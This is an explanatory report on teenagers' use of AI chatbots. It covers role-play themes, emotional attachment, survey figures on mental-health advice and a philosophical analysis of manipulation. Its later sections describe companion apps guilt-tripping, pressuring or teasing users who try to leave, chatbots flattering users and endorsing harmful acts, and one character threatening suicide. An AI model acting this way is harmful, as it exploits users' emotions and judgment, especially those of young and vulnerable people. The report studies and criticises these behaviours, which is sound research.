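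### What children typed into chatbots

Several of the researchers who measured chatbot use with Aura's parental monitoring app also looked at what the children wrote. Their article, *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, July 2026), covers 3,363 young people who used Aura's optional keyboard and typed into at least one of 88 generative AI apps between January and September 2025. About 69% were 13 to 17. Parents listed 98 as under 10, including eight listed as one year old, so some of the ages are wrong or a relative was using the device.

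The researchers grouped everything one child typed into one app on one day into a "user-app-day", for a total of 42,355. They read samples and defined 11 themes, partly using Common Sense Media's earlier categories. Two people labeled records by hand, with 80% agreement on the 40 records they both labeled. After settling the disagreements, the team had 360 labeled records. They used these to test an OpenAI language model, which labeled the full set. The model scored 0.81 on a measure that combines wrong labels and missed ones, where 1 is perfect. This is accurate enough for broad comparisons, but small differences between themes could be due to labeling errors.

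A user-app-day counted toward a theme if the theme appeared even once, and it could count toward several themes. Romantic role-play meant a flirty or affectionate scene without sex, such as declaring love or using pet names, and sexual role-play meant a sexually explicit scene. Either kind of scene had to last at least two turns. Friend-like conversation included asking the chatbot about its day. Violence included any punch or killing, even in a story, so a sword fight with a dragon slayer would count.

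The table leaves out bare greetings and two themes about emotional support. The last column is the number of user-app-days with a theme divided by the number of users with that theme.

| Theme | Share of users | Share of user-app-days | User-app-days per user with the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as a tool, such as for homework or questions | 83% | 62% | 9.4 |
| Friend-like conversation | 25% | 6% | 3.1 |
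| Violence | 21% | 15% | 9.2 |
| Other role-play | 18% | 9% | 6.0 |
| Sexual role-play | 16% | 15% | 11.8 |
| Requests for sexual material or information | 16% | 3% | 2.6 |
| Practice for real social situations | 15% | 3% | 2.4 |
| Romantic role-play | 15% | 8% | 7.1 |

Friendly chat was common but occasional. Fewer users did sexual role-play, but they came back to it far more often. The researchers call violence the second most common theme. That is true by number of days, but more users chatted with a chatbot as if with a friend than wrote anything violent.

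Between 16% and 31% of users did romantic or sexual role-play, depending on how many did both. The true share is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because the two often occurred on the same day. These records therefore also suggest less romance than Hinduja and Patchin's "more than a third", even though the list of apps leaves out chatbots in web browsers and so overrepresents companions. But the records cover nine months at most, and the survey may have asked about a teen's whole life.

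Companion apps such as Character.AI, PolyBuzz and CHAI had the highest proportions of romantic and sexual role-play. But ChatGPT has so many users that it appeared under every theme. More than 450 of the 852 users who had friend-like conversations had them with ChatGPT, and more than 100 used it for romantic role-play. A parent who forbids only companion apps therefore hasn't ruled out friend-like conversations or romantic role-play.

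The differences by age run opposite to what most people would guess.

| Share of user-app-days with the theme | Under 12 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Use as a tool | 47–53% | 80% |
| Violence | 15–24% | 6–8% |
| Sexual role-play | 11–19% | 2–8%, sexual or romantic |
| Romantic role-play | 6–14% | 2–8%, sexual or romantic |

These percentages are shares of each group's own chatbot days, so they don't show that 10-year-olds do more sexual role-play than 17-year-olds. Older teens have more homework to use chatbots for, which can lower the share of their days that include role-play. The under-12 group is also small, with 429 users and 4,362 user-app-days, while one user in the full sample had 364. A few users who role-play often, or older siblings on a shared tablet, could change the group's shares a lot. Parents of young children may also be more likely to buy a monitoring app if they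 already have a reason to worry.

Users typed the most words on days with violence, followed by days with sexual and then romantic role-play. The researchers suggest this shows greater engagement, which may be right, but some of the difference comes from the type of activity, since a story takes more typing than a math question.

The keyboard recorded only the child's half of each conversation, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the child or the chatbot had started the romance. They also couldn't tell whether the child was writing a story or thought of the chatbot as a boyfriend or girlfriend. One of their invented examples of romantic role-play, "My cheeks blushed when he called me pretty", could fit either case.

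The records probably miss some of the more explicit conversations, because users could switch the keyboard off. They also miss conversations on school devices. Laird and colleagues found that 31% of students who talk with AI for personal reasons do so on a device, tool or software from their school. Six of the keyboard study's nine authors work for Aura, and two of them own shares in it.

### Teens who wrote about their attachment

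Researchers at Drexel University in Philadelphia used posts on Reddit, a site of public discussion forums, to study what attachment to a chatbot is like. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) analyzed posts made on the Character.AI forum between January 2023 and April 2025. Character.AI accepted users from the age of 13 at the time, and began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025.

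The team searched for words such as "addict", "obsess", "attach" and "unhealthy", and had 5,535 posts after cleaning the results. A language model picked out 497 that seemed to come from teenagers, and the researchers cut these to 318 by hand. They then looked for reasons for use, ways of quitting, and six signs psychologists use to describe behavioral addiction, such as withdrawal and relapse.

Teens were frustrated with their own use in 60 posts (19%), described strong attachment to a character in 43 (14%), and described a companion they treated as real, sometimes as a romantic partner, in 22 (7%). One had thought of a character as a girlfriend for months and thought about her all day. Another couldn't sleep before an update for fear that "my lover might be gone by morning". These two teens fit what people imagine when they read about romantic companionship much better than a boy asking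 ChatGPT about a text message does.

These percentages are shares of posts that the team found by searching for words about addiction and attachment, so they don't show how common attachment is among teenagers, or even on Character.AI. A teen who role-plays casually for half an hour has little reason to post about it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. The headline of Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* implies a trend among teens in general, which posts selected for concern can't show.

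The writers' ages are also uncertain. The researchers say the writers disclosed that they were 13 to 17, but the researchers had told the model to accept posts that only implied this. In a test on 100 posts, the model and one researcher agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

A larger follow-up from the same group covers more than one platform. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, used software to sort 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts in forums about chatbots. Users described comfort, exploring who they were and rehearsing relationships, along with dependence and lost contact with people. Some complained that a character had turned romantic or sexual against their wishes, so users don't always seek the romance. Some felt guilt or grief even though they knew the character was artificial. This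 study has the same weakness as the first, because the researchers again searched for signs of attachment and overuse, and told their model to favor quotations about them.

### Replacement or practice

Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, describes the "social displacement hypothesis", the idea that the time and effort a person puts into an AI companion are taken away from human relationships. He also worries that because an AI partner is always patient and has no needs of its own, a user may come to see ordinary friction with a real partner as a sign that something is wrong.

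In 24 of the 318 Reddit posts, teens wrote about neglecting or losing relationships, and one had stopped answering the friend who introduced them to Character.AI. A teenager who spoke to CBS News said that with AI "you are always right". He decided to use AI less after a friend used a chatbot to write the message that ended a two-year relationship.

In Common Sense Media's survey, 31% of teens found talking with AI companions at least as satisfying as talking with real friends, according to CBS News. Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* gives nearly the same share, but only for teens who had taken a serious matter to an AI instead of a person. Either way, the figure combines teens who prefer the AI with teens who like both equally. It also measures satisfaction, and a teen can enjoy talking with an AI without spending less time with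 other people. Spark and Stitch Institute also reports that 80% of companion users spend more time with real friends than with AI companions.

Some see teenagers' relationships with chatbots as play or practice. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues point out that children invent imaginary companions and that many teens feel close to celebrities they have never met. They see a bond with a chatbot as a new form of pretend play, harmless in itself, though teens sometimes come to take it for real. CSBA reported that conversation or social practice was the most common social use of companions in Common Sense Media's survey, at 18% of all teens. Grohol thinks people with social anxiety could use an AI partner to practice communicating and setting boundaries.

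Such practice may not help with real people. Asking someone out is hard mainly because they might say no, and a chatbot that nearly always says yes removes that risk. None of these studies tested whether teens who rehearsed with a chatbot did any better afterward.

In 18 of the Reddit posts, teens used Character.AI less after their social lives improved. One saw no point in role-playing with a bot after getting a boyfriend, writing "I had the real thing". The chatbot seems to have substituted for company these teens lacked, and it didn't stop them from finding someone. But teens who never found anyone couldn't have written such a post. Grohol cites a review of research on loneliness and internet use, which found that some people used online contact to reconnect with others, while people who already found company threatening used it to withdraw. Much of the research he draws on concerns adults.

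Most teens spend too little time on chatbots for them to replace friends. The median user in the keystroke study typed into a generative AI app on four days in nine months and sent six messages on a typical day of use. Even if the keyboard missed most of their use, they would still have plenty of time for friends. It is much more plausible that chatbots displace friends for the few teens who spend hours on them. One teen on Reddit reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, nearly 13 hours a day, which has to take time away from sleep, school or other people.

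## Advice and emotional support

Of the chatbot users in Hinduja and Patchin's survey, 65.6% had used a chatbot for advice or guidance and 49.2% for emotional or mental health support, or about 39% and 30% of all teens in the sample. The 30% figure for emotional or mental health support is roughly twice what better-documented US surveys suggest for the same age group, and more than ten times what researchers found in English schools.

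### Advice, support and treatment

People who ask for everyday advice want to know what to do, while those who seek emotional support hope to feel better. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), which draws on interviews about AI and emotional support, includes an example of each. One is asking a chatbot how to word an email to a grieving friend. In the other, a young man told the interviewers that he had felt empty one night, had nobody to talk to, and went to ChatGPT.

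Treatment involves much more than advice. A psychologist who treats a 15-year-old for panic attacks works out what is wrong, chooses a method, sees the teen regularly, checks whether the attacks become less frequent, and is responsible if things go badly. A teen who types a few lines to ChatGPT gets none of that, even if the reply includes the same breathing exercise the psychologist would recommend.

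Many conversations mix advice and emotional support. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told Chatterjee that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK? Will my GPA still be fine?" His GPA question has a factual answer, but he plainly wanted reassurance too. He could truthfully have reported advice, emotional support or both to Hinduja and Patchin. At least 14.8% of the users in their survey reported both, since the two shares add up to 114.8%.

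### RAND's two surveys

Researchers at RAND and several universities have twice asked Americans aged 12 to 21 about getting advice from AI when upset. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports the first survey, conducted in February and March 2025 with two probability panels, RAND's American Life Panel and Ipsos' KnowledgePanel. The researchers defined generative AI, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and My AI as examples, and asked whether respondents had sought "advice or help" from it when feeling sad, angry or nervous. They chose plain words so that 12-year-olds would understand the question.

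McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) reported the second survey, from November 2025, in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. This time they used only the American Life Panel, whose adult members can agree to let minors in their households take part. They asked about "AI chatbots", added Character.AI and Meta AI to the examples, and added "stressed" to the list of feelings.

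| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, of those contacted | 1,058 of 2,125 | 1,009 of 1,727 |
| Had ever asked AI for such advice | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Ages 18–21 | 22.2% | 24.1% |
| Ages 12–17 (calculated) | About 8% | About 16% |
| Asked at least monthly, among those who had asked | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| Asked at least monthly, among everyone (calculated) | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Found the advice somewhat or very helpful, among those who had asked | 92.7% | 91.7% |

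The figures for ages 12 to 17 follow from the others. In the first survey, 18- to 21-year-olds made up 37% of the weighted sample, so the share x among younger respondents satisfies

0.37 × 22.2 + 0.63 × x = 13.1

which gives x ≈ 7.8%. The same calculation for November gives 15.9%. Use among minors therefore seems to have doubled in about eight months, while it hardly changed among young adults. The first survey had only 147 respondents aged 18 to 21, though, so their 22.2% is a rough figure.

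RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a rise of more than 40% in a year. The whole increase came from people who "hardly ever" asked, who went from about 4.5% to 11% of everyone, while the share who asked at least once a month didn't rise. Some of the increase is probably real, because chatbot use in general was growing. Some may come from the word "stressed", since anyone who once asked ChatGPT how to get through finals week could answer yes. The second sample was also a little older after weighting, which accounts for about one of the six percentage points.

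Among those who had asked by November, 26.3% did so monthly, 10.8% weekly and 5.8% daily or nearly every day. The daily group is about 1% of all young people. RAND pointed out that the share who had asked a chatbot, 19.2%, is close to the 19.8% who receive counseling from a mental health professional. McBain and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't equivalent, since one question to a chatbot was enough to count.

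Young women and girls were more likely than males to have asked a chatbot for advice (25.0% against roughly 14%), and older respondents were more likely to have asked than younger ones. Of those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months, 27.7% had also asked a chatbot, compared with about 17% of the rest. Black users were far more likely than white users to ask at least monthly, but that result is based on 16 Black users. Black users were less likely to find the advice helpful in the first survey, but there was no significant difference in the second. These groups are too small to give either result much weight yet.

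Of those who had asked a chatbot for advice, 63.3% had told nobody about it, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. The researchers worry that doctors and parents won't learn of bad advice in time to correct it. That concern is fair for teens who ask every week, but more than half of these users hardly ever asked, and a teen may not mention a single question about exam nerves because there isn't much to tell.

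### From 2.7% to 30%

*General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found a far lower share in England. Its data come from the OxWell Student Survey, which students fill in anonymously during the school day. From February to May 2025, 24,132 students, mostly aged 11 to 18, reached a question about where they had sought mental health support in the past year, and 662 (2.7%) chose "AI/LLM platforms (e.g. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot)".

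But the Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers*, which surveyed nearly 11,000 teens in England and Wales, puts the share at 25% for the past year. In the United States, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. That is about 32% of all the children surveyed, since 86% used AI. Hopelab cites a Pew figure of 12% of US teens.

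| Survey | Ages and place | What counted | Period | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | Mostly 11–18, England | Mental health support from AI | Past year | 2.7% |
| Pew | 13–17, US | Emotional support or advice from chatbots | Not stated | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 12–17, US | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Ever | About 16% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | 13–17, England and Wales | Mental health support from AI chatbots | Past year | 25% |
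| Hinduja and Patchin | 13–17, US | Emotional or mental health support | Probably ever | About 30% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17, US | Discussing feelings or personal problems | Ever | About 32% |

Timing and age explain much of the gap between England and RAND's latest figure. RAND's first survey ran in nearly the same months as the English one, and only about 8% of its 12- to 17-year-olds had asked AI for advice. The English students were also young, with an average age of 14. In RAND's November data, about 10% of 12- to 14-year-olds had asked, compared with 19% of 15- to 17-year-olds. Adjusting for age lowers the 8% to about 7%, which is still more than twice England's 2.7%.

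The difference between "ever" and "past year" can't matter much. ChatGPT was less than two and a half years old when the English survey began, and use was growing quickly, so most teens who had ever asked it for support had probably done so recently.

Question wording could explain most of the remaining difference. Okechukwu and colleagues point out that many surveys ask how people use AI and list mental health as one of the uses. OxWell instead asked where students had gone for mental health support, and listed AI among sources ranging from websites to specialist services. Sharda, who was nervous about his chemistry test and wanted help, would have had to say yes to RAND's question. He might well have left AI unticked on a list that included specialist mental health services.

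The schools in the English sample were mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and the researchers didn't choose them at random. A quarter of the students who agreed to take part stopped before the question about AI. But even if 25% of the students who stopped had used AI for support, the overall figure would rise only to about 8%.

The Youth Endowment Fund's 25% is therefore hard to reconcile with 2.7%. Both figures cover mental health support in the past year and come largely from English teenagers. The fund's article treats chatbots as one kind of online support, and a shorter list of online sources may have helped more teenagers remember using them. Its sample had no 11- and 12-year-olds, and its survey may have come later in the year. But framing and age seem unlikely to account for a ninefold difference, most of which remains unexplained. The article gives neither the exact question nor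 the recruitment method.

Hinduja and Patchin's 30% is also high. They probably surveyed teens in May 2025, between RAND's two surveys, when RAND's method would have given roughly 8% to 16%. Teens may have understood "emotional or mental health support" more broadly than "advice", and a broad phrase did produce a similar figure, 32%, in Common Sense Media's survey about ten months later. But Hinduja and Patchin's figures for friendship and romance were also several times as high as other researchers'. That suggests the cause was either the sample or something the questions had in common, such as the way they asked about reasons for use.

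The best estimate seems to be that 12% to 16% of US teenagers had deliberately asked a chatbot for help with their feelings by the end of 2025. Pew and RAND both used probability panels and found similar shares, even though they asked different questions.

### Does poor mental health lead to chatbots, or the reverse?

In October 2026, Chatterjee reported on two new surveys. One, by Common Sense Media, showed how early children start using chatbots. The other, by the Jed Foundation, a nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among young people, linked chatbot use with mental health.

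The Jed Foundation surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. Its July preview of the results, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), reported that nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. Those students were more likely to have poor mental health, to be lonely and to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behavior, as were students who used AI for emotional support, problem-solving advice or companionship.

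The students came from 21 schools and districts that take part in the foundation's programs, so they aren't a national sample. Some of those schools may have joined because they were already worried about their students. The preview also didn't report how large the differences were.

In March 2026, Common Sense Media found a similar pattern in its survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Among AI users who felt lonely often or sometimes, 45% had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. The organization wrote that lonely teens may be seeking support from AI, or that relying on AI may be displacing healthier ways of coping.

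There is good evidence that distress leads young people to chatbots. The Youth Endowment Fund found that 38% of teens who had been victims of serious violence had used a chatbot for mental health support, compared with 23% of teens with no such experience. In England, students who often went short of food were more likely to have used AI for support. Chatbots don't cause violence or hunger, so either the hardship came first or something else, such as poverty, caused both the hardship and the chatbot use.

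The Jed Foundation's question also guarantees part of the link between using AI when sad, stressed or lonely and worse mental health, because students who rarely feel that way have few occasions to use AI in those moods. The same comparison would make almost any source of help look bad. Students who see a school counselor, for example, are surely in worse mental health, on average, than those who don't. The link could therefore appear even if chatbots did their users some good.

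Using chatbots this way could still be harmful. A girl who takes every quarrel to ChatGPT may stop confiding in friends who could have helped her, and then feel lonelier. Anne Maheux, the University of North Carolina psychologist whose team used the device records, told Chatterjee that preliminary data from other researchers suggest AI use may also worsen the problems that led children to it. So far there is much less evidence for this than for distress leading children to use chatbots.

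Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, said the data don't show which came first. A student's suicidal thoughts may have begun before she first used a chatbot. To find out more, researchers would have to question the same students several times and see whether those who start confiding in a chatbot do worse afterward than equally unhappy classmates who don't. Even that could mislead, since students whose lives are about to get harder may be more likely to start. An experiment that assigned chatbot use at random would avoid this problem.

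### Why young people ask a chatbot

In the spring of 2026, Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving interviewed 30 people aged 14 to 22. Some firmly opposed using AI for emotional support, and others used it regularly. Thirty interviews can't show how common their reasons are, but they show the kinds of things people have in mind when they answer yes in a survey.

Several interviewees didn't want to burden their friends. "You don't want to trauma dump all over your friends," one young woman said. Another had been confiding in a friend about trouble with a partner, but turned to ChatGPT after the friend went through a breakup and couldn't bear to hear about it.

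Others liked the privacy. One teenage girl asked a chatbot questions about her body because she expected no judgment from it. A young adult who reported severe trust issues felt safe because "you can just delete a ChatGPT log". That confidence may be misplaced, because chatbot companies can have data breaches and have their own reasons to use what people type. In Common Sense Media's survey, 71% of children knew that chatbots might use their messages for training.

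The speed and detail of chatbots' answers mattered too. When a teenage boy had a big soccer game coming up and his team's best player was injured, his father's advice to focus on the game didn't help, but a chatbot's steps for calming down did. A young woman asked a chatbot at four in the morning how to manage stress and got a grounding exercise that many mental health resources also recommend. But one interviewee who had grown used to instant replies became irritated when friends took longer to respond.

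In a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 by The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health, 65% of those who had used generative AI for their mental health said one reason was that they had nobody they trusted to confide in. By contrast, of the 662 English students who had used AI for support, 92.1% had also gone elsewhere for it, and nearly half had used health or social services. Even so, 63.2% wanted more support than they had.

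### What "helpful" tells us

The 91.7% in RAND's November survey combines the 25.0% who found the advice very helpful with the 66.7% who found it somewhat helpful. The only other choice was "not helpful". OxWell offered students "helpful", "unhelpful" and "neither", and 55.9% chose "helpful" while 31.4% chose "neither". A teen who got a bland but harmless reply would probably have picked "somewhat helpful" in RAND's survey and "neither" in OxWell's. American and English teens may therefore have had much more similar experiences than the two percentages suggest.

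How reliable a user's rating is also depends on what the user asked for. The soccer player wanted to calm down, and he knew better than anyone whether he had. But suppose a girl asks ChatGPT whether her constant tiredness could be depression, and it tells her she just needs more sleep. She asked because she didn't know, so she can't tell whether the answer is right. If it relieves her, she may call it helpful and put off seeing a doctor who would have disagreed.

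According to The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, which reports the survey with Surgo Health, many young people felt better shortly after using AI, but this didn't consistently lead to good experiences over time. Neutral or bad experiences were more common when AI replaced care.

Flattery is another problem, and RAND warned that it might explain some of the high ratings. One young woman told Hopelab that she asks ChatGPT whether she is in the wrong after an argument, because her friends tend to take her side. But ChatGPT's answer is also based only on her account. A teenage girl in the same interviews thought chatbots pander to people, and asked why anyone used to that would "go talk to somebody who might disagree with you".

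Hopelab cites research by Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that chatbots were more likely than humans to endorse users' unethical, harmful or illegal behavior. People who got personal advice from a flattering chatbot became less willing to take responsibility and apologize. A boy who has insulted his best friend could feel understood after such a conversation and rate it very helpful, but then lose the friend because he didn't apologize.

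Neither RAND nor the OxWell researchers assessed the advice itself. That would require having clinicians read the conversations or following up with the teens some months later. Clinicians might well approve of the grounding exercise, but other researchers have found that chatbots endorsed dangerous plans proposed by users posing as teens in distress.

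## What it means to be manipulated or pressured by a chatbot

In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, 23.1% of chatbot users said they had felt manipulated or pressured by a chatbot. That is about 480 respondents, or 14% of all the teens surveyed. It is hard to tell what happened to them, because people use "manipulation" for anything from a calculated lie to an irritating pop-up, and neither Florida Atlantic University nor Gallagher gave an example.

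### The related complaints

More users, nearly a third (32.3%), said a chatbot had made them uncomfortable by asking for personal details. Seventeen percent said a chatbot had shared false information about them, and 12.1% had found one dishonest. Some teens also felt monitored or pressured to reveal secrets. In Robb and Mann's survey, about a third of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, so complaints of this general kind aren't limited to one sample.

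More users reported that a chatbot had given false information about them than reported that one had been dishonest, so at least 4.9% of users reported false information without reporting dishonesty. They may have thought that lying requires knowing that what you say is false. Chatbots invent facts. For example, one might tell a boy who asks what it knows about him that he plays the cello at a school he never attended.

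Quite different things could also make a teenager feel monitored. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. One woman took it as a sign of real care when her companion brought up a small detail she had mentioned days earlier. A 14-year-old might find the same thing creepy. Another woman was visiting her boyfriend when her companion app sent her notifications, including "Hey, where are you?", which most people would find creepy at any age.

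### Persuasion, manipulation, pressure and annoyance

Suppose a girl tells her AI companion that she is going to bed, and its reply keeps her in the chat. If the reply points out that she has a history test in the morning and hasn't reviewed the last chapter, it is persuading her with a reason she can judge for herself. If it hints at a secret that doesn't exist, she stays because of a false belief. If it warns that the companion will be cold to her tomorrow, she can see what is going on, but leaving now means facing that coldness. If an ad covers the screen, she may just be annoyed.

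Most people would say the invented secret is manipulation, but philosophers disagree about why. In one influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that people commonly count guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as manipulation, even though these are hard to miss.

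A second account treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to hold a faulty belief, desire or emotion, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. This covers guilt trips, even obvious ones. If the girl stays because she feels guilty about leaving a program alone for the night, her guilt doesn't fit the situation, even if she can see where it came from.

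Trickery doesn't cover the threat to be cold tomorrow, since the girl may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation can be either trickery or pressure, where pressure means attaching a bad consequence to refusal while leaving refusal possible. Hinduja and Patchin's phrase "manipulated or pressured" covers both. That is sensible for a survey, but we can't tell how many of the 23.1% experienced trickery and how many experienced open pressure.

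To manipulate someone is to get them to do something through a hidden influence, a false belief or a misplaced feeling, instead of a reason they could weigh. This definition is looser and more useful than the one sometimes given, that manipulation bypasses a person's judgment. Taken literally, that would cover little besides hypnosis and subliminal messages, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

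Annoyance differs from all of these because something can annoy a person without being meant to influence a decision. Nagging is in between. One request to rate an app is a nuisance, but twenty may wear a person down until they agree just to make the requests stop.

### Feeling manipulated and being manipulated

A teenager can be manipulated without noticing it. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the most dangerous and effective kinds of manipulation work on people who don't fully realize how or why their judgment is changing. A boy who stays up until 2 a.m. because his chatbot companion keeps promising to reveal something may remember the evening as wonderful, and so answer no to Hinduja and Patchin's question.

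Teens can also report manipulation when they weren't manipulated. A girl who has heard that chatbots are built to hook people might see an ordinary offer to draw up a study schedule as a trick and answer yes, though nothing in the offer bypassed her judgment. Other teens may have spotted a real attempt and ignored it, so it never influenced them.

The 23.1% is the share of users who noticed something they disliked and were willing to call it manipulation. The share whom chatbots actually manipulated could be higher or lower.

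### Whether a program can manipulate anyone

Many definitions of manipulation require intent. The political theorist Gregory Whitfield, for example, calls it an "intentional attempt by an agent" to change what someone else wants or does. A language model produces text that is likely to follow the text before it. If it has no aims, then its pleas for a user to stay are no more manipulative than a sad song, however strong their effect. A person could still be the manipulator, such as a manager who ordered the pleas or a user who wrote a possessive character for others to chat with.

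Others think manipulation requires less than this. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate without being aware of any intention to do so, as long as they want some result and are reckless about how they get it. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, favors a criterion of indifference. The encyclopedia describes a related view, in which a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method shows them any reason to act. It adds that this view still requires a certain frame of mind. But the view could be extended fairly easily from a person who doesn't care about reasons to a system that produces whatever keeps people chatting, whether or not they have a reason to stay.

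*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines intention by a system's behavior and makes no claim about whether the system has a mind. A system intends a behavior if people can understand it as planning how that behavior will affect some objective. One sign would be repeatedly adjusting its behavior in ways that maintain or increase its influence over a person. The paper also discusses a simpler test with four conditions: the system could have acted otherwise, it can observe the result, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it.

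A companion's plea at bedtime meets the first two conditions. The program could have written "good night", and it receives the girl's next message if she stays. It is less clear whether the program foresees that she will stay. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because any benefit to the program probably came earlier, during training, when its developers rewarded replies of a certain kind. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes counting a technique as purposefully manipulative if the system is rewarded for pursuing an outcome through a particular action and people have little awareness of how that action is changing them.

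The second answer seems more useful for judging chatbots because it depends on facts about a system's rewards and behavior that someone could check, though outsiders will struggle to do so without knowing what the system is optimizing. The first answer still matters for assigning blame, since a court can fine a company but not a language model.

### Five cases

A companion that pleads with a user not to leave is the clearest case. The plea isn't hidden, so it doesn't count as manipulation under the strictest version of the hidden-influence account. But it plays on a misplaced feeling and makes leaving unpleasant. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants deleted her companion after her exams, and its goodbye made her "second-guess everything".

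Follow-up questions are harder to judge, since friends and teachers ask them all the time. Chen and Hiniker found that the companions ended nearly every exchange with one. When a man told his companion that talking had made him feel better, it asked whether the feeling was a soft warmth or just relief, and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. One such question isn't manipulation, but if a company adds one to every reply because it lengthens chats, while users take it for curiosity, the practice as a whole is a hidden influence. A transcript alone isn't enough to tell whether this is happening, because it doesn't show why the questions are there.

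A request for a birth date at sign-up is normally not manipulation. The request is open, and companies need some such information to treat 13-year-olds differently from adults. A teen may still find it uncomfortable, and might then be among the 32.3%. The same request would be more troubling if a companion chatbot made it after the teen had confided in it for an hour, on the pretext of planning a birthday surprise, because the teen would be giving personal data to a company while thinking of it as sharing with a friend.

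Likewise, a prompt to subscribe is an ordinary sales pitch if it appears after a fixed number of messages. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study had an AI boyfriend who angrily blocked her when they argued, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay for more. The payment screen may have been the same in both cases, but she reached it because she was trying to repair a relationship. It is unknown whether anyone at the company planned this.

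Finally, a user may ask a chatbot to play a villain. The encyclopedia gives drama and games as settings where playing on emotions or misleading someone may not be wrong. A villain who lies to the hero of a story isn't manipulating the teenager who is writing the hero's lines. That changes if the villain begs the teenager not to close the app, because that is a real-life decision.

The user must also have agreed to the role-play. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants dated a character that another user had based on a book. She hadn't read the book and thought he was a gentleman. He turned out to be possessive, told her to change her dress before a party, and threatened to kill himself when she tried to break up. Although she knew he wasn't real, he scared her so much that she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

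### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

These interviews with 16 people show what can happen, but not how often. Some had posted publicly about their relationships, and they chose which parts of their chats to share. To get a count, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps reply when a user says goodbye.

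The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user and exchange four pairs of messages with a companion. They then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of the researchers then labeled the replies and agreed almost perfectly.

Of the 1,000 replies from PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai, 374 (37.4%) contained at least one manipulative tactic. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. None of the 200 replies from the sixth app, a mental wellness companion called Flourish, was manipulative. The study's summary gives the 37% as a share of 1,200 "real farewells", but the share is 31% when Flourish is included, and the farewells did not come from real users.

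Some of the labels are debatable. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", but many hosts say the same to departing guests. The researchers also picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Some of these may have been written as jealous lovers, and a person who chose one on purpose might expect it to be clingy.

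De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes. The participants then had to say goodbye, and each received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table covers 250 participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 50 for each tactic.

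| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the 374 manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent afterward | Average messages sent afterward | Reacted negatively, among those who wrote back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | Not applicable | 16 seconds | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Hints that there is something more to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 4.1% |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 32.6% |
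| Presses the user for an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 10.9% |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 6.4% |
| Claims to need the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 20.8% |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

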